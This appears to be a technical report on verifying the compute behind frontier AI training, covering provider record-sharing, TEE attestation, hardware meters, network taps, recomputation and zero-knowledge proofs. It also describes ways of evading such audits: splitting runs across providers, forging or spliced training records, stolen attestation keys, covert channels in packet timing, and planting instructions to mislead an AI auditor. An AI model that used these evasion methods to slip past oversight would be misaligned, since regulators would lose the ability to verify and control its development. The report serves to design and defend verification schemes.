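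Rahman's simulations suggest that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed threshold using sites too small to fall under any proposed registration rule. Hardware for a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about three times as much as at a single site. The simulations rest on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and Rahman considers the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain. Ansari gives a similar account of the sceptics' strongest argument, which is that frontier runs could stop being physically visible within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. For now, the efficiency lost in distributed training and the number of chips it needs still favour the auditor, at least at the American threshold.

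### What providers would have to share

One provider can easily recognise a run spread over its own data centres. Heim and colleagues think it is harder to combine records from several providers, because they compete with each other and regard details of their customers' jobs as commercially sensitive. Exchanging such details may also break antitrust law. A central body that collects reports from each provider and sends back only questions avoids much of this problem, but it then holds a very revealing database.

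The reports would not need code, data or weights. For the customer in the table, providers A, B and C would each have to supply:

- an identifier for the customer that is the same at all three;
- the start and end of each job;
- the chips used and the operations performed;
- the declared purpose and the provider's own classification;
- the amount of data sent to and received from outside, and the addresses at the other end.

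The customer identifier is the hardest item. If each provider invents its own code for a customer, the central body can't tell that the purchases come from the same company. The code must be based on something that stays the same across providers, such as a company registration number, and the body must know which subsidiaries belong together. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that providers share information to detect one buyer acting as several customers. It adds that so few organisations buy compute on this scale that a government team could investigate them and make spot checks.

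Providers also have to count operations the same way. Pluralis measured 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP for its run, over a quarter more than the design estimate, so a total that mixed measurements with design estimates would be unreliable. Chip-hours would be easier to add, as in a compute account, and an inspector could work out the FLOP for the few customers who came near the threshold.

The assumption of fewer than ten providers may not last. Seferis and Fist say the exact number isn't important, and the assumption is plausible for whole frontier runs, but a provider needs far less hardware to host one part of a run. Each job in the table takes about 14,600 H100s for two months, less than a thousandth of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide in late 2025. Heim and colleagues warn that matching would become even harder if the number of providers grew. The reporting duty should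 therefore depend on the size of the job and apply to every provider that can host such a job.

Some runs have no single customer. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, joining and leaving as they liked. An auditor using the Seferis and Fist method starts from one customer's jobs, so they would have seen at least 70 small customers and no reason to combine their jobs. The organisers worked in the open, so an auditor could have read about the run. A private group organised in the same way would be harder to find, and the auditor would have to link its jobs by the data they exchanged instead of by their owner.

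### Missing records and developers' own data centres

If provider B is in a country that does not report, the regulator does not see jobs 2 and 4. The remaining three add up to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the customer appears to be within the law. Missing provider C's report would matter less, because the other four jobs still add up to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A method that depends on totals can fail when one large provider is missing, and the regulator may not know which provider that is.

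Seferis and Fist regard coordination between jurisdictions as a political problem and the main obstacle to their scheme. They suggest that providers might exchange records voluntarily before any international body exists. Even without the foreign government's consent, a regulator can still question the companies within its reach and require the developer to declare all the compute behind a model, wherever it was used. Provider A's records would show that job 3 began by importing several terabytes of weights, and the developer could have to say where those weights came from. During May and June, A and C would also see regular traffic to an address abroad. The regulator could not measure the compute used at B from this evidence, but it would know that the total of 9 × 10^25 is incomplete.

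When a developer owns the data centres it uses, as Meta did when it trained its Muse Wonder models on Prometheus, no outside provider reports on the run. An auditor would have to check the developer's own reports against the chip inventory and the record of chip-hours.

A power meter outside the operator's control, such as the one Kimpson and colleagues propose, could provide separate evidence that a site was training. It should still work if the developer uses decoupled groups, since the chips within each group still work in step. It could not show that two sites were training the same model, because groups that don't wait for each other need not draw power in the same pattern. To show that, the auditor would need records of the data passing between the sites, or access to the weights at both.

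## Auditing work inside encrypted environments

Developers rarely want to show an auditor their weights, and some already encrypt them to hide them from the company that hosts their chips. How much this hinders an audit depends on which of three quite different techniques, all called encryption, the developer uses.

The most familiar kind of encryption protects data in storage or crossing a network. Chips can't do ordinary arithmetic on data encrypted this way, so they have to decrypt it first. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, point out that anyone with enough control over the machine can then read the weights, prompts and outputs in its memory.

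Confidential computing protects data while chips process it. The work runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the kind CSET would use for signing location checks, and the hardware encrypts data whenever it leaves that area.

With homomorphic encryption, a chip calculates directly on encrypted numbers and produces an encrypted answer that only the customer can decrypt, but this is very slow. Gloria Z (2026) reports in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that researchers seem to agree that trusted execution environments (TEEs) are the more practical way to keep AI inference private.

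| Technique | Hidden from the provider | Still visible to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption in storage and transit | Stored files and data on the network | Data in use, if the provider looks; chips, hours, power and traffic volume |
| TEE | Also code, weights and data during use | Chips, hours, power, and the volume and timing of traffic |
| Homomorphic encryption | The data, even from the chip itself | The same outward signs, but chip time greatly overstates the useful work |

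An outside auditor can get all these outward signs from the provider. If the 60-day run on 50,000 H100s had taken place entirely inside TEEs, the provider would still have billed for 72 million GPU-hours, and the auditor could still have made the hardware estimate of about 10^26 FLOP. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing does not increase power draw. The once-a-second rhythm of training should also remain, because the chips still work in step, but Asad and Grunseid's benchmark did not test this.

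The auditor loses some detailed readings. The software that reports a chip's utilisation runs inside the customer's protected machine, where the provider cannot check it. Nvidia also disables detailed profiling and precise timing in this mode because the readings could leak secrets, so the auditor cannot use checks that rely on detailed performance counters.

### How attestation works

A TEE would be of little use to an auditor without attestation, a signed statement by a chip about which hardware and software it is running. The process has six steps:

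1. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate that the key belongs to a genuine product.
2. When the machine starts, the chip checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware and refuses to run any other. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe this check for Nvidia's chips.
3. The processor creates a confidential virtual machine, which behaves like an ordinary computer but has memory that the owner cannot read.
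4. As software loads, the hardware calculates a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The combined fingerprint is called the measurement.
5. The auditor sends a fresh random number. The chip returns a report containing that number, the measurement and the firmware versions, signed with a key that traces back to the manufacturer's certificate.
6. The auditor checks the signature, compares the measurement with that of the approved software, and looks up whether the firmware has known flaws.

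An AI chip produces its own report, which the host computer can attach to the one from its main processor.

A valid report proves that a chip with a certified key started with the approved software, and the random number shows that nobody is replaying an old report. The report doesn't prove that the software does what its developers claim. To check that, the auditor has to read the source code and confirm that it produces a program with the right fingerprint. Settings that the measurement leaves out can also change how an approved program behaves. The security firm Trail of Bits stressed this danger when it examined WhatsApp's private AI system, according to Gloria Z.

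The report also doesn't show how much work the chip did or what other chips were doing. The owner could run the approved program in one virtual machine and a forbidden one in another on the same computer, and the first would still produce a perfect report. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, in which 1% of the capacity is unaccounted for. At full speed, that 1% would take about 116 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At 40% utilisation it would take about 290 days, and reaching the American threshold of 10^26 would take 79 years. The same gap would therefore undermine the treaty but hardly matter under current American rules.

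### A meter that reports only a total

To learn how much work the chips did, the auditor can require the approved software to include a meter. The meter runs inside the TEE and sees each operation that the training program sends to the chips. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes

FLOP = 2 × m × k × n

so the meter needs only the sizes of the matrices, not the numbers in them. It could not use Nvidia's normal profiling tools, because confidential mode disables them.

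The developer's training code would run in the same protected environment as the meter, so the approved software must also prevent that code from changing the count. This is harder than protecting a customer's code from the machine's owner, which is what TEEs are usually used for.

In the example run, the 50,000 chips would fill 6,250 servers of eight chips each. At the end, every server would send the auditor a signed report:

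| Field | Report from one server |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Matches the approved meter |
| Chips | Eight certified identities |
| Period | 60 days |
| Operations performed | 2.05 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Random number | Matches the auditor's |

The 6,250 totals add up to 1.28 × 10^26 FLOP, a third more than the design estimate of 9.6 × 10^25. Both figures can be correct. Developers often save memory by discarding results from the forward pass and calculating them again during the backward pass. If this developer repeated the whole forward pass, its chips would perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. Scher and Thiergart warn of the same mismatch, giving the example of a run declared as 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Baker and colleagues distinguish "model FLOP", which count each operation once, from "hardware FLOP", which include the repeats. A law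 that sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP has to specify which count applies, because this run is below the threshold in model FLOP but above it in hardware FLOP.

The total reveals little about the model. A run with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens takes the same compute as one with 800 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. The software could reveal even less by signing only a statement that the total was above or below the threshold.

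The meter must also keep count across interruptions. Meta's training of Llama 3 was interrupted 466 times in 54 days (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). If the count returned to zero at each restart, the final report would miss most of the work, so every saved copy of the weights would need a signed record of the compute used to produce it. The auditor must also compare the chip identities in the reports with the inventory and ask what any chips missing from the reports were doing.

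### Readiness and cost

By April 2026, TEEs on AI chips could already protect jobs on several GPUs, because NVIDIA had released a protected mode for servers with eight Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. Ansari judged that month that these TEEs needed more research before regulators could rely on them, partly on the outdated ground that they did not yet support such jobs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* now describes a single protected environment covering a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs, and NVIDIA lists the rack as in full production.

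A run on 50,000 such chips would still span about 700 racks, and data would have to pass securely between them. On the Blackwell servers that Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential mode blocks the fast direct route from a GPU to the network, so data has to go through the main processor instead. They did not measure how much this slows a large run, but they expect that later hardware won't need the extra step.

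The slowdown is clearer within one server. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs on eight B200 chips with protection on and off. Well-configured inference ran about 1–3% slower with protection on, which fits the 2% loss given in NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. With standard software, the loss could reach 30–40%. Training in 16-bit arithmetic took 10–13% longer, almost entirely because the chips had to encrypt their messages to each other. The same slowdown would add six to eight days to the 60-day run.

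Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that verification hardware would become a significant burden once it added more than 1–2% to costs in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, or 20% with high-level support. By that standard, inference in TEEs is cheap enough for routine audits today, but training is not.

Commercial demand may help prepare TEEs for use in audits. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have built AI services around TEEs to show users that the companies cannot read their messages. Gloria Z suggests that an auditor could request the same attestations that users' devices already check. But these services run finished models, so they do less to prepare TEEs for audits of training.

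### Training outside the TEE

Another approach is to train on ordinary chips and use a TEE only to check the training afterwards. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, AF-Tune, built for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights they are not allowed to see.

The cloud company divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. It saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends the customer hashes of them. The customer chooses which blocks to check only after receiving the hashes. A TEE on an ordinary processor repeats the calculations in those blocks and reports to the customer whether the results match, without revealing the weights.

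In tests on language models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, AF-Tune made training 11–36% slower, depending on the size of the blocks. This was no faster than the protected training that Asad and Grunseid measured, though the two experiments used different models and software. AF-Tune's advantage is that the training chips do not need TEEs. However, its records are large. For the larger model, the setting that stored the least data produced 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training samples, or about 87 terabytes for a million.

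Checking a sample of blocks works best against widespread cheating. If the company falsified 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten at random would expose it about 65% of the time, and checking 50 more than 99% of the time. If it falsified only one block, ten checks would have a 1% chance of finding it.

A compute auditor could use the method to confirm that a declared run used the stated model, data and number of steps, which would support the design estimate. The method would not reveal a second, undeclared run.

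### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Today's TEEs were designed to protect customers' data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware designed for verification. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would pair an AI chip with a small "guarantee processor" that monitors the data and instructions going in and out of the chip, and seal the two in an enclosure. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also disable the chip. The design would be public, so that parties who distrust each other could inspect it and check randomly chosen devices against it.

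Petrie and Aarne describe how these processors could count the FLOP behind a model trained on many chips:

1. Each chip restarts to clear its memory, and its guarantee processor sets its count to zero.
2. The processor counts the operations on its own chip. It also keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip that has contributed to its data.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, it sends the log too.
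4. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher count.
5. The sum of all the entries is the compute that could have influenced the result.

The log's separate entries for each chip prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the log would take up only about 30 megabytes.

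A developer could try to reset the count by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back as outside data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the device accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor has approved the data or if their hash is already several months old. They calculate that if the device stopped each run at 10^26 FLOP and imposed a three-month wait, a developer running jobs in sequence would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27. This would address compute structuring without combining records from different providers. But it would delay honest work, such as training on last week's customer conversations, unless an auditor approved the data quickly.

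The counter follows only data that one chip passes to another. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that it may therefore miss the compute used in reinforcement learning on failed attempts that the developer discards.

A simpler meter could use the H100's existing internal counters, which track its operations. Ansari considers these the cheapest basis for a meter but the weakest against a determined cheat, because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. He would use them for domestic regulation of cooperative providers. Another simpler design would spread thousands of metering circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100, but no single sealed boundary would protect them.

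The full flexHEG design is years away. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would displace older chips in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began serious work. If one started now, that would be between 2030 and 2034. Adding the processor to existing servers, for example by replacing their network cards, would be quicker, but an owner could detach it more easily.

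### Who controls the keys

All of these attestations depend on secret keys, which in today's TEEs are created and certified by a few manufacturers. Anyone who obtained a chip's key, or could get a false one certified, could sign a report with any measurement and any FLOP total without having the chip. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of the technology to accept. As with location pings, the problem is worst between rivals, because a Chinese inspector checking an American data centre would be trusting companies that the US government can pressure.

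One possible remedy is to derive each key from random physical variations in the chip, so the manufacturer does not choose it. Someone would still have to certify which chips are genuine. Petrie and Aarne also suggest fitting guarantee processors from several manufacturers and comparing their outputs, so a single dishonest supplier could not falsify the result.

The owner of a machine may also be able to obtain its keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers have extracted secret keys that attestation relies on. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to a widely used type of TEE, cites two recent papers on physical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Designers of verification schemes usually exclude such attacks. PAL*M (2026), a system for attesting to properties of large models, assumes that nobody physically tampers with the hardware, and Jin and colleagues do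 not analyze attacks on TEEs.

This assumption is reasonable for a bank that rents chips from a large cloud company. The main physical threat there is a rogue employee, and locked cages and cameras offer some protection. But when a developer runs its own data centre and is itself the subject of the audit, it controls the cages and cameras and can study the hardware for as long as it likes. A developer that rents its chips would find it harder to cheat, because it would need the provider's help to tamper with them.

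The design of the audit affects how much damage a stolen key can do. In the example run, the developer would have to falsify reports from nearly 1,400 of the 6,250 servers to bring the total below 10^26 FLOP, even if each false report showed no work. But if one machine added up the other machines' totals, the developer would need to compromise only that machine. The auditor should therefore collect the signed reports and add them up itself. This helps less against an attack that uses only software, because the developer might be able to repeat it on every server.

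### Domestic audits and rival states

Petrie and Aarne think that TEEs may be secure enough for domestic regulation, though probably not against a sophisticated adversary with unrestricted access to the machines. A company has to keep a conspiracy small because any employee involved might report it. If inspectors examine machines at random, the company can tamper with only as many as it could plausibly report as lost. Cheating is still possible, and Petrie and Aarne point to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass tests they should have failed.

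A state could assign hundreds of specialists to the task and keep their work secret. It might also influence the chips' design or manufacture to introduce weaknesses that inspectors would struggle to find. Petrie and Aarne would still use TEEs between states, supported by tamper-evident seals, intelligence work and separate sensors, as a stopgap while engineers develop more trustworthy hardware.

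Regulators have good reason to rely on TEEs in domestic audits, provided that attestation is not the only evidence. A regulator can compare the signed totals with the chip inventory, the provider's bills and power readings. A developer that forged a report of no work would have to explain why the server drew 11 kilowatts for 60 days. Rival states can make similar comparisons, but they also need checks that do not require a chip both sides trust.

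## Checking declared work without seeing it

An auditor with a developer's weights, code and data could repeat the training and compare the results, but no leading developer would hand these over, least of all to a rival state. The developer can instead keep its records, commit to them in advance so that it can't rewrite them later, and let the auditor test a random sample without reading it.

### Shavit's scheme

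Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed this approach for large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) It works as follows:

1. Firmware on each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights, known as checkpoints.
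3. The auditor inspects a random sample of chips and collects the hashes of their snapshots.
4. For each snapshot, the developer supplies a hash of the transcript that produced it.
5. The two sides check securely that training from that transcript would lead to that snapshot, and that no other valid transcript would.

A forbidden run would leave snapshots on thousands of chips, and the developer would have no transcript of a lawful run that matched them. The auditor could check more than the amount of compute. Shavit's examples include the type of training data, the share of reinforcement learning and the finished model's test scores.

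The developer hands over the hashes before it knows which records the auditor will choose, so they act as commitments. A hash reveals practically nothing about a record too long to guess, and nobody can feasibly produce a different record with the same hash. For a large collection, the developer can build a Merkle tree by hashing the records, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and so on until only one remains. If the tree covers a billion records, the developer can later prove that one of them belongs to it by revealing about 30 other hashes.

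Shavit assumes that the developer will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. Random checks can deter such a developer even if each has only a modest chance of catching it, but they do not deter one willing to break the rules openly. Many chips already sold in 2023 lacked the security features the scheme needs, and Shavit acknowledges that these unmonitored chips limit how small a run the auditor can detect. The scheme also relies on each chip's firmware to save its snapshots correctly, so rival states would again have to agree on a chip they both trust.

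### Why a compute total may be too coarse

Cankaya's 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a newer design that collects its evidence from the cables around the chips. The design is meant for an agreement between rival states, each of which may be colluding with all of its companies. Cankaya invited experts to point out mistakes in the draft.

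Cankaya argues that both a model's total training FLOP and the share of compute that goes into training are too coarse to reveal secret development or use. Suppose an agreement allowed companies to run only approved models and banned their use in covert influence campaigns. A company that used an approved model for such a campaign could report the same totals as one that obeyed the ban. Cankaya considers this the hardest kind of violation to detect, and therefore wants evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model.

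The argument is convincing for rules about what models do, but weaker for rules that limit how much compute is used. To enforce a 10^26 FLOP threshold or a 15% cap on research, an auditor needs a reliable total and would use individual records mainly to test it. Evidence on every pass is also far more sensitive, and Cankaya asks readers whether requiring it is too ambitious.

### One record's path through the system

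Suppose a customer sends a question to a model in a monitored data centre. The record of that job would pass through these stages:

1. The question enters a group of servers through a fibre-optic cable, and the answer leaves by the same route. A network tap, a device that copies passing traffic, hashes both along with everything else on the line. It doesn't know where one job ends and the next begins.
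2. The tap sends the hashes out on a fibre that splits in two, so the auditor and the developer receive identical copies. The developer calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, which confirms that the tap has sent nothing else.
3. The developer stores the plain traffic, or keeps what it needs to reproduce it, and writes a list of which hashes belong to which job.
4. At any later time, the auditor picks some hashes at random and sends the selection over a one-way link to an isolated facility inside the developer's data centre.
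5. The developer feeds in the plain records. Computers in the facility check them against the hashes, run the model on the question again and compare the answers.
6. Software then checks whether the job followed the rules, for instance whether the model was on the approved list.
7. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, the facility releases the result, which may consist of nothing more than the hashes it checked.

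If a record is missing or doesn't match its hash, the developer has failed the test outright. If the recomputed answer differs, either the developer made a false declaration or there was a technical fault, and the two sides must investigate. If the computers produce different answers, nothing leaves the facility until someone finds out why.

The auditor can also recheck old records years later with better software, so a cheater has to fool those future checks as well as today's.

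### What the taps can catch

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies such a tap in detail. The tap would sit just inside the point where the encryption of outside traffic ends, so that it hashes unencrypted data. If the company also encrypts its internal traffic, the tap hashes the encrypted version and the company keeps the keys for later.

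A cheater could hide messages in the technical labels on each packet of data, or in the timing of the packets. The device therefore overwrites the free parts of the labels with random numbers and changes the timing. If one side chose these numbers alone, it could use them to send a message, so each side commits to a number before either reveals its own. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

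This tap sits between the data centre and the outside world. It is meant to stop the developer from getting the results of a hidden job out, but it doesn't directly prevent the job from running. An auditor enforcing a limit on training would want to detect the run itself, which is harder. Cankaya suggests either treating the whole training cluster as one sealed unit or tapping the much faster links between its servers. Baker and colleagues calculate that at 100 gigabytes a second, a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could store only a sample. Links between individual chips carry about ten times as much data, and tapping them would mean modifying some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre.

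The developer might also send data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks defenders should aim to keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second, because stopping them completely is much harder. At one kilobit a second, sending out the weights of a trillion-parameter model would take about 500 years. The same leak could carry roughly 60 tokens of text a second, which is far less than a large cluster produces but could still include valuable answers.

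### The jointly trusted facility

Both parties have to trust the isolated facility, but neither trusts the other's chips. Inspecting the chips together isn't enough. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

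The proposed facility would instead contain at least three sets of computers with different suppliers, hardware and software. The developer trusts one set, the auditor another and a third party the last. All three receive the same inputs, and nothing leaves the facility unless their outputs match. A cheater would have to make all three produce the same false answer to corrupt the result unnoticed. Both sides still need to inspect the parts that control where data flows, but these are simple. A basic fibre splitter, for example, is made of fused glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

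Running a large model again requires fast AI chips, which are far too complex to inspect. Cankaya proposes putting each chip under the control of a much simpler trusted computer, which gives the chip the inputs but not the answer the developer claimed. A sabotaged chip then can't simply return the claimed answer, although a developer that supplies the inputs might try to hide the answer in them.

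The developer faces the greater risk here because the auditor's computers handle the developer's secrets, and even a few leaked bits could matter. The auditor's machine could, for instance, leak one bit by deliberately producing a fault that blocks a result, so the parties would agree in advance how many faults to tolerate before investigating. The facility might occupy only three server racks, so strict security would be much more practical there than across a whole data centre.

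Somebody also has to decide what the facility tests for. Baker and colleagues compare fixed software, human auditors and AI auditors. Programmers writing fixed software have to foresee every trick. Human auditors can follow up on what they find, but they will remember the secrets they have seen. An AI auditor can follow up too, and the parties can wipe its memory afterwards. However, the developer could plant instructions in its own records to mislead the AI auditor, and Cankaya lists resistance to such attacks as an unsolved problem.

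### How many records to check

If the auditor checks each record with probability s and a violation spans v records, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − s)^v

If a violation spans 500 records and an auditor checks 1% of all records at random, the chance of checking at least one of those 500 is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. If each record covers one hour of a cluster's work, 500 records cover about three weeks.

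The result depends heavily on how many records the violation covers. At the same 1% rate, the auditor would catch a violation of 50 records only 39% of the time, and one of five records 5% of the time. The formula also assumes that checking a violating record always reveals the violation. If checks miss half of the violating records they cover, the chance of catching a 500-record violation drops to about 92%.

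The auditor's choice of records must also be unpredictable, and every job must leave a record. Jobs in a hidden data centre leave none, so the auditor still needs the chip inventory and the compute account.

Checking 1% of records takes a lot of computation when there are billions of them. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 GPUs serve 17 billion requests a day, so the auditor would have to recompute 170 million. A fixed number of checks takes much less computation. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the records are false, however many there are. But 0.1% of 17 billion is 17 million requests, and the chance that 3,000 checks would catch a violation of just 500 requests is about 1 in 11,000. A small sample can therefore support a claim about how a company used most of its compute, but it can't rule out a brief violation.

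### When the recomputed result differs

Repeating a calculation on an AI chip often gives slightly different numbers, even when no one has cheated. The chip rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In the 32-bit format commonly used for running totals, numbers near 100 million are eight apart, so adding 1 to 100 million changes nothing. Therefore (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. AI chips divide long sums among many small processors and may combine the partial results in whatever order they arrive. If the auditor simply tolerates small differences, a cheater can hide information in them.

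For inference, Baker and colleagues identify six causes of mismatch and a remedy for each. For example, the developer can record the random numbers used to select the model's words, and repeat whole batches of requests instead of single ones. It can also calculate with integers, because their sums are normally the same in any order.

Cankaya believes companies can keep their usual arithmetic if they record the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model was divided among chips, and the size of each batch. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment. With these details, a program can reproduce the original rounding exactly, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, using a program not yet optimised for speed. Other researchers use statistical tests to judge whether small numerical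 differences are consistent with the declared model.

Training is more difficult. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, report that forcing a fixed order of operations slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6–8.2%. In very large models, several chips often share the work of each layer. The existing settings that guarantee a fixed order reduce the communication speed between those chips by 64–89%, so someone would have to write new software. Baker and colleagues point out that Google avoided much of this difficulty by training its first Gemini models on infrastructure that always gives the same result.

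Chips also occasionally make errors that trigger no warning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, which would mean 720 to 7,200 errors in the 72-million-GPU-hour run. A cheater could try to pass off deliberate changes as such errors, and reliably telling the two apart is still an open problem. Cankaya proposes a trial of the system first, to learn which false alarms are normal.

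### Forged records that still match

Even an exact match proves only that the declared steps lead to the declared result, which the developer may have reached another way. Baker and colleagues describe training code that learns nothing and overwrites the weights with finished ones hidden in the "training data". An auditor who reran this code would get the declared weights, even though the developer never reported the real training.

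The auditor can make such forgeries harder by requiring the starting weights and data order to come from a random process that both sides can check. The auditor can also test whether each checkpoint has memorized the data it has just seen, as a model in training normally does. Researchers have done only limited tests of these defences. A random data order is also impossible in reinforcement learning when the model produces its own training data as it goes.

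A developer could also join the records of two different runs. Only the record at the join would be wrong, and a 1% sample would miss it 99 times out of 100. The auditor therefore needs a test that takes little compute to run on every record, as well as a more compute-intensive test to run on a few. One option for the first test is to look for sudden jumps in the weights.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

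A zero-knowledge proof would let the auditor check a calculation without rerunning it or placing a device near the unencrypted data. The developer would prove that it has hidden data that produce the stated result when put through a known calculation. For one training step, the hidden data would be the weights and the training text. The auditor would see only their hashes and the hash of the updated weights.

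In 2023, Shavit considered such proofs far too slow for large training runs. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker's group later reported an estimate that proving a training run would multiply the computation required by about 500,000. At that rate, the 50,000 chips that trained the example model in 60 days would need about 82,000 years to prove the run.

Proofs of inference are much closer to practical use. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. Cankaya calculates that 100 such chips, equal to 0.05% of the fleet of 200,000 GPUs, could prove about 11,000 passes a day. If every proof succeeded, the auditor could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. However, zkLLM first converts the model to a simpler kind of arithmetic, so it proves a slightly different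 calculation from the one the company's chips performed.

The proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, published in June 2026, would prove the actual arithmetic of a training run:

1. Before training, the developer commits to a private description of the procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. It also declares limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP.
2. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. Network taps hash the traffic between servers.
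3. The auditor chooses a step and a random set of numbers within it.
4. The developer repeats that step on its own chips and passes the numbers to a proving program. The program checks that they match the earlier hashes and that the sampled arithmetic is correct.
5. Each proof also carries a running total of FLOP, which must stay below the declared limit.

The proposal still needs the network taps, because otherwise the developer could invent consistent records for a calculation that never happened. It is more efficient than older methods because ordinary chips do the calculation and the proof only has to check a sample. If 1% of the entries in a table of results were falsified, an auditor checking 4,605 random entries would miss the falsification about once in 10^20 attempts.

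For a model the size of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the paper estimates that preparing for the proofs would add 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. Most of this pays for keeping the order of operations fixed. The proofs themselves are expected to add a further cost of less than 1% of the training budget.

Their figures imply that a cluster of 1,024 GPUs would need about seven hours to prove one full step, so it could prove about 200 in 60 days. If all 200 proofs succeeded, the auditor could be 95% confident that no more than 1.5% of the run's steps were false. The auditor could also ask for proofs that cover only part of a step, which need less computation.

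### What the 2026 proposal has yet to demonstrate

So far, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have a detailed blueprint, a cost estimate and the slowdown figures for the 7-billion-parameter model, but no working proof of training. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a complete language model in the arithmetic that chips use. The team's first target is a model with a million parameters, about 400,000 times fewer than Llama 3.1 has. They call this the riskiest item on their list and accept that failure could force them to redesign the whole method.

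It is one of 13 open problems. Another is to make a central part of the training calculation repeatable without a large slowdown. A third is to match the traffic a tap records with the numbers the chips were exchanging, which is hard because the standard communication software has no fixed, documented format. The basic design also excludes reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Many leading models depend on at least one of these.

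The paper estimates that a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, or by mid-2029, if work on these problems advances in parallel. This is plausible for the engineering tasks, but the timetable also depends on an unproven piece of mathematics, which makes it much less certain.

### Six layers and their readiness

Network taps and recomputation are part of a larger scheme by Baker and colleagues. They define a layer as a set of similar methods that could, if fully developed, verify an agreement from end to end. Each layer therefore also needs a way to deal with hidden data centres. Their assessment dates from 2025:

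| Layer | Source of evidence | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Some versions are common, but current ones are probably breakable; secure versions may require millions of new chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Simpler versions could fit existing machines; the strongest need redesigned hardware, and analysing the data is an unsolved problem |
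| Physical sensors with recomputation | Power readings and reruns of sampled work | Could fit existing machines, but needs new sensors, secure facilities and further research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Ready to introduce; effectiveness uncertain |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions in what staff say | Simple and well precedented; accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages, hacking | Already in use; other countries can't easily check the findings |

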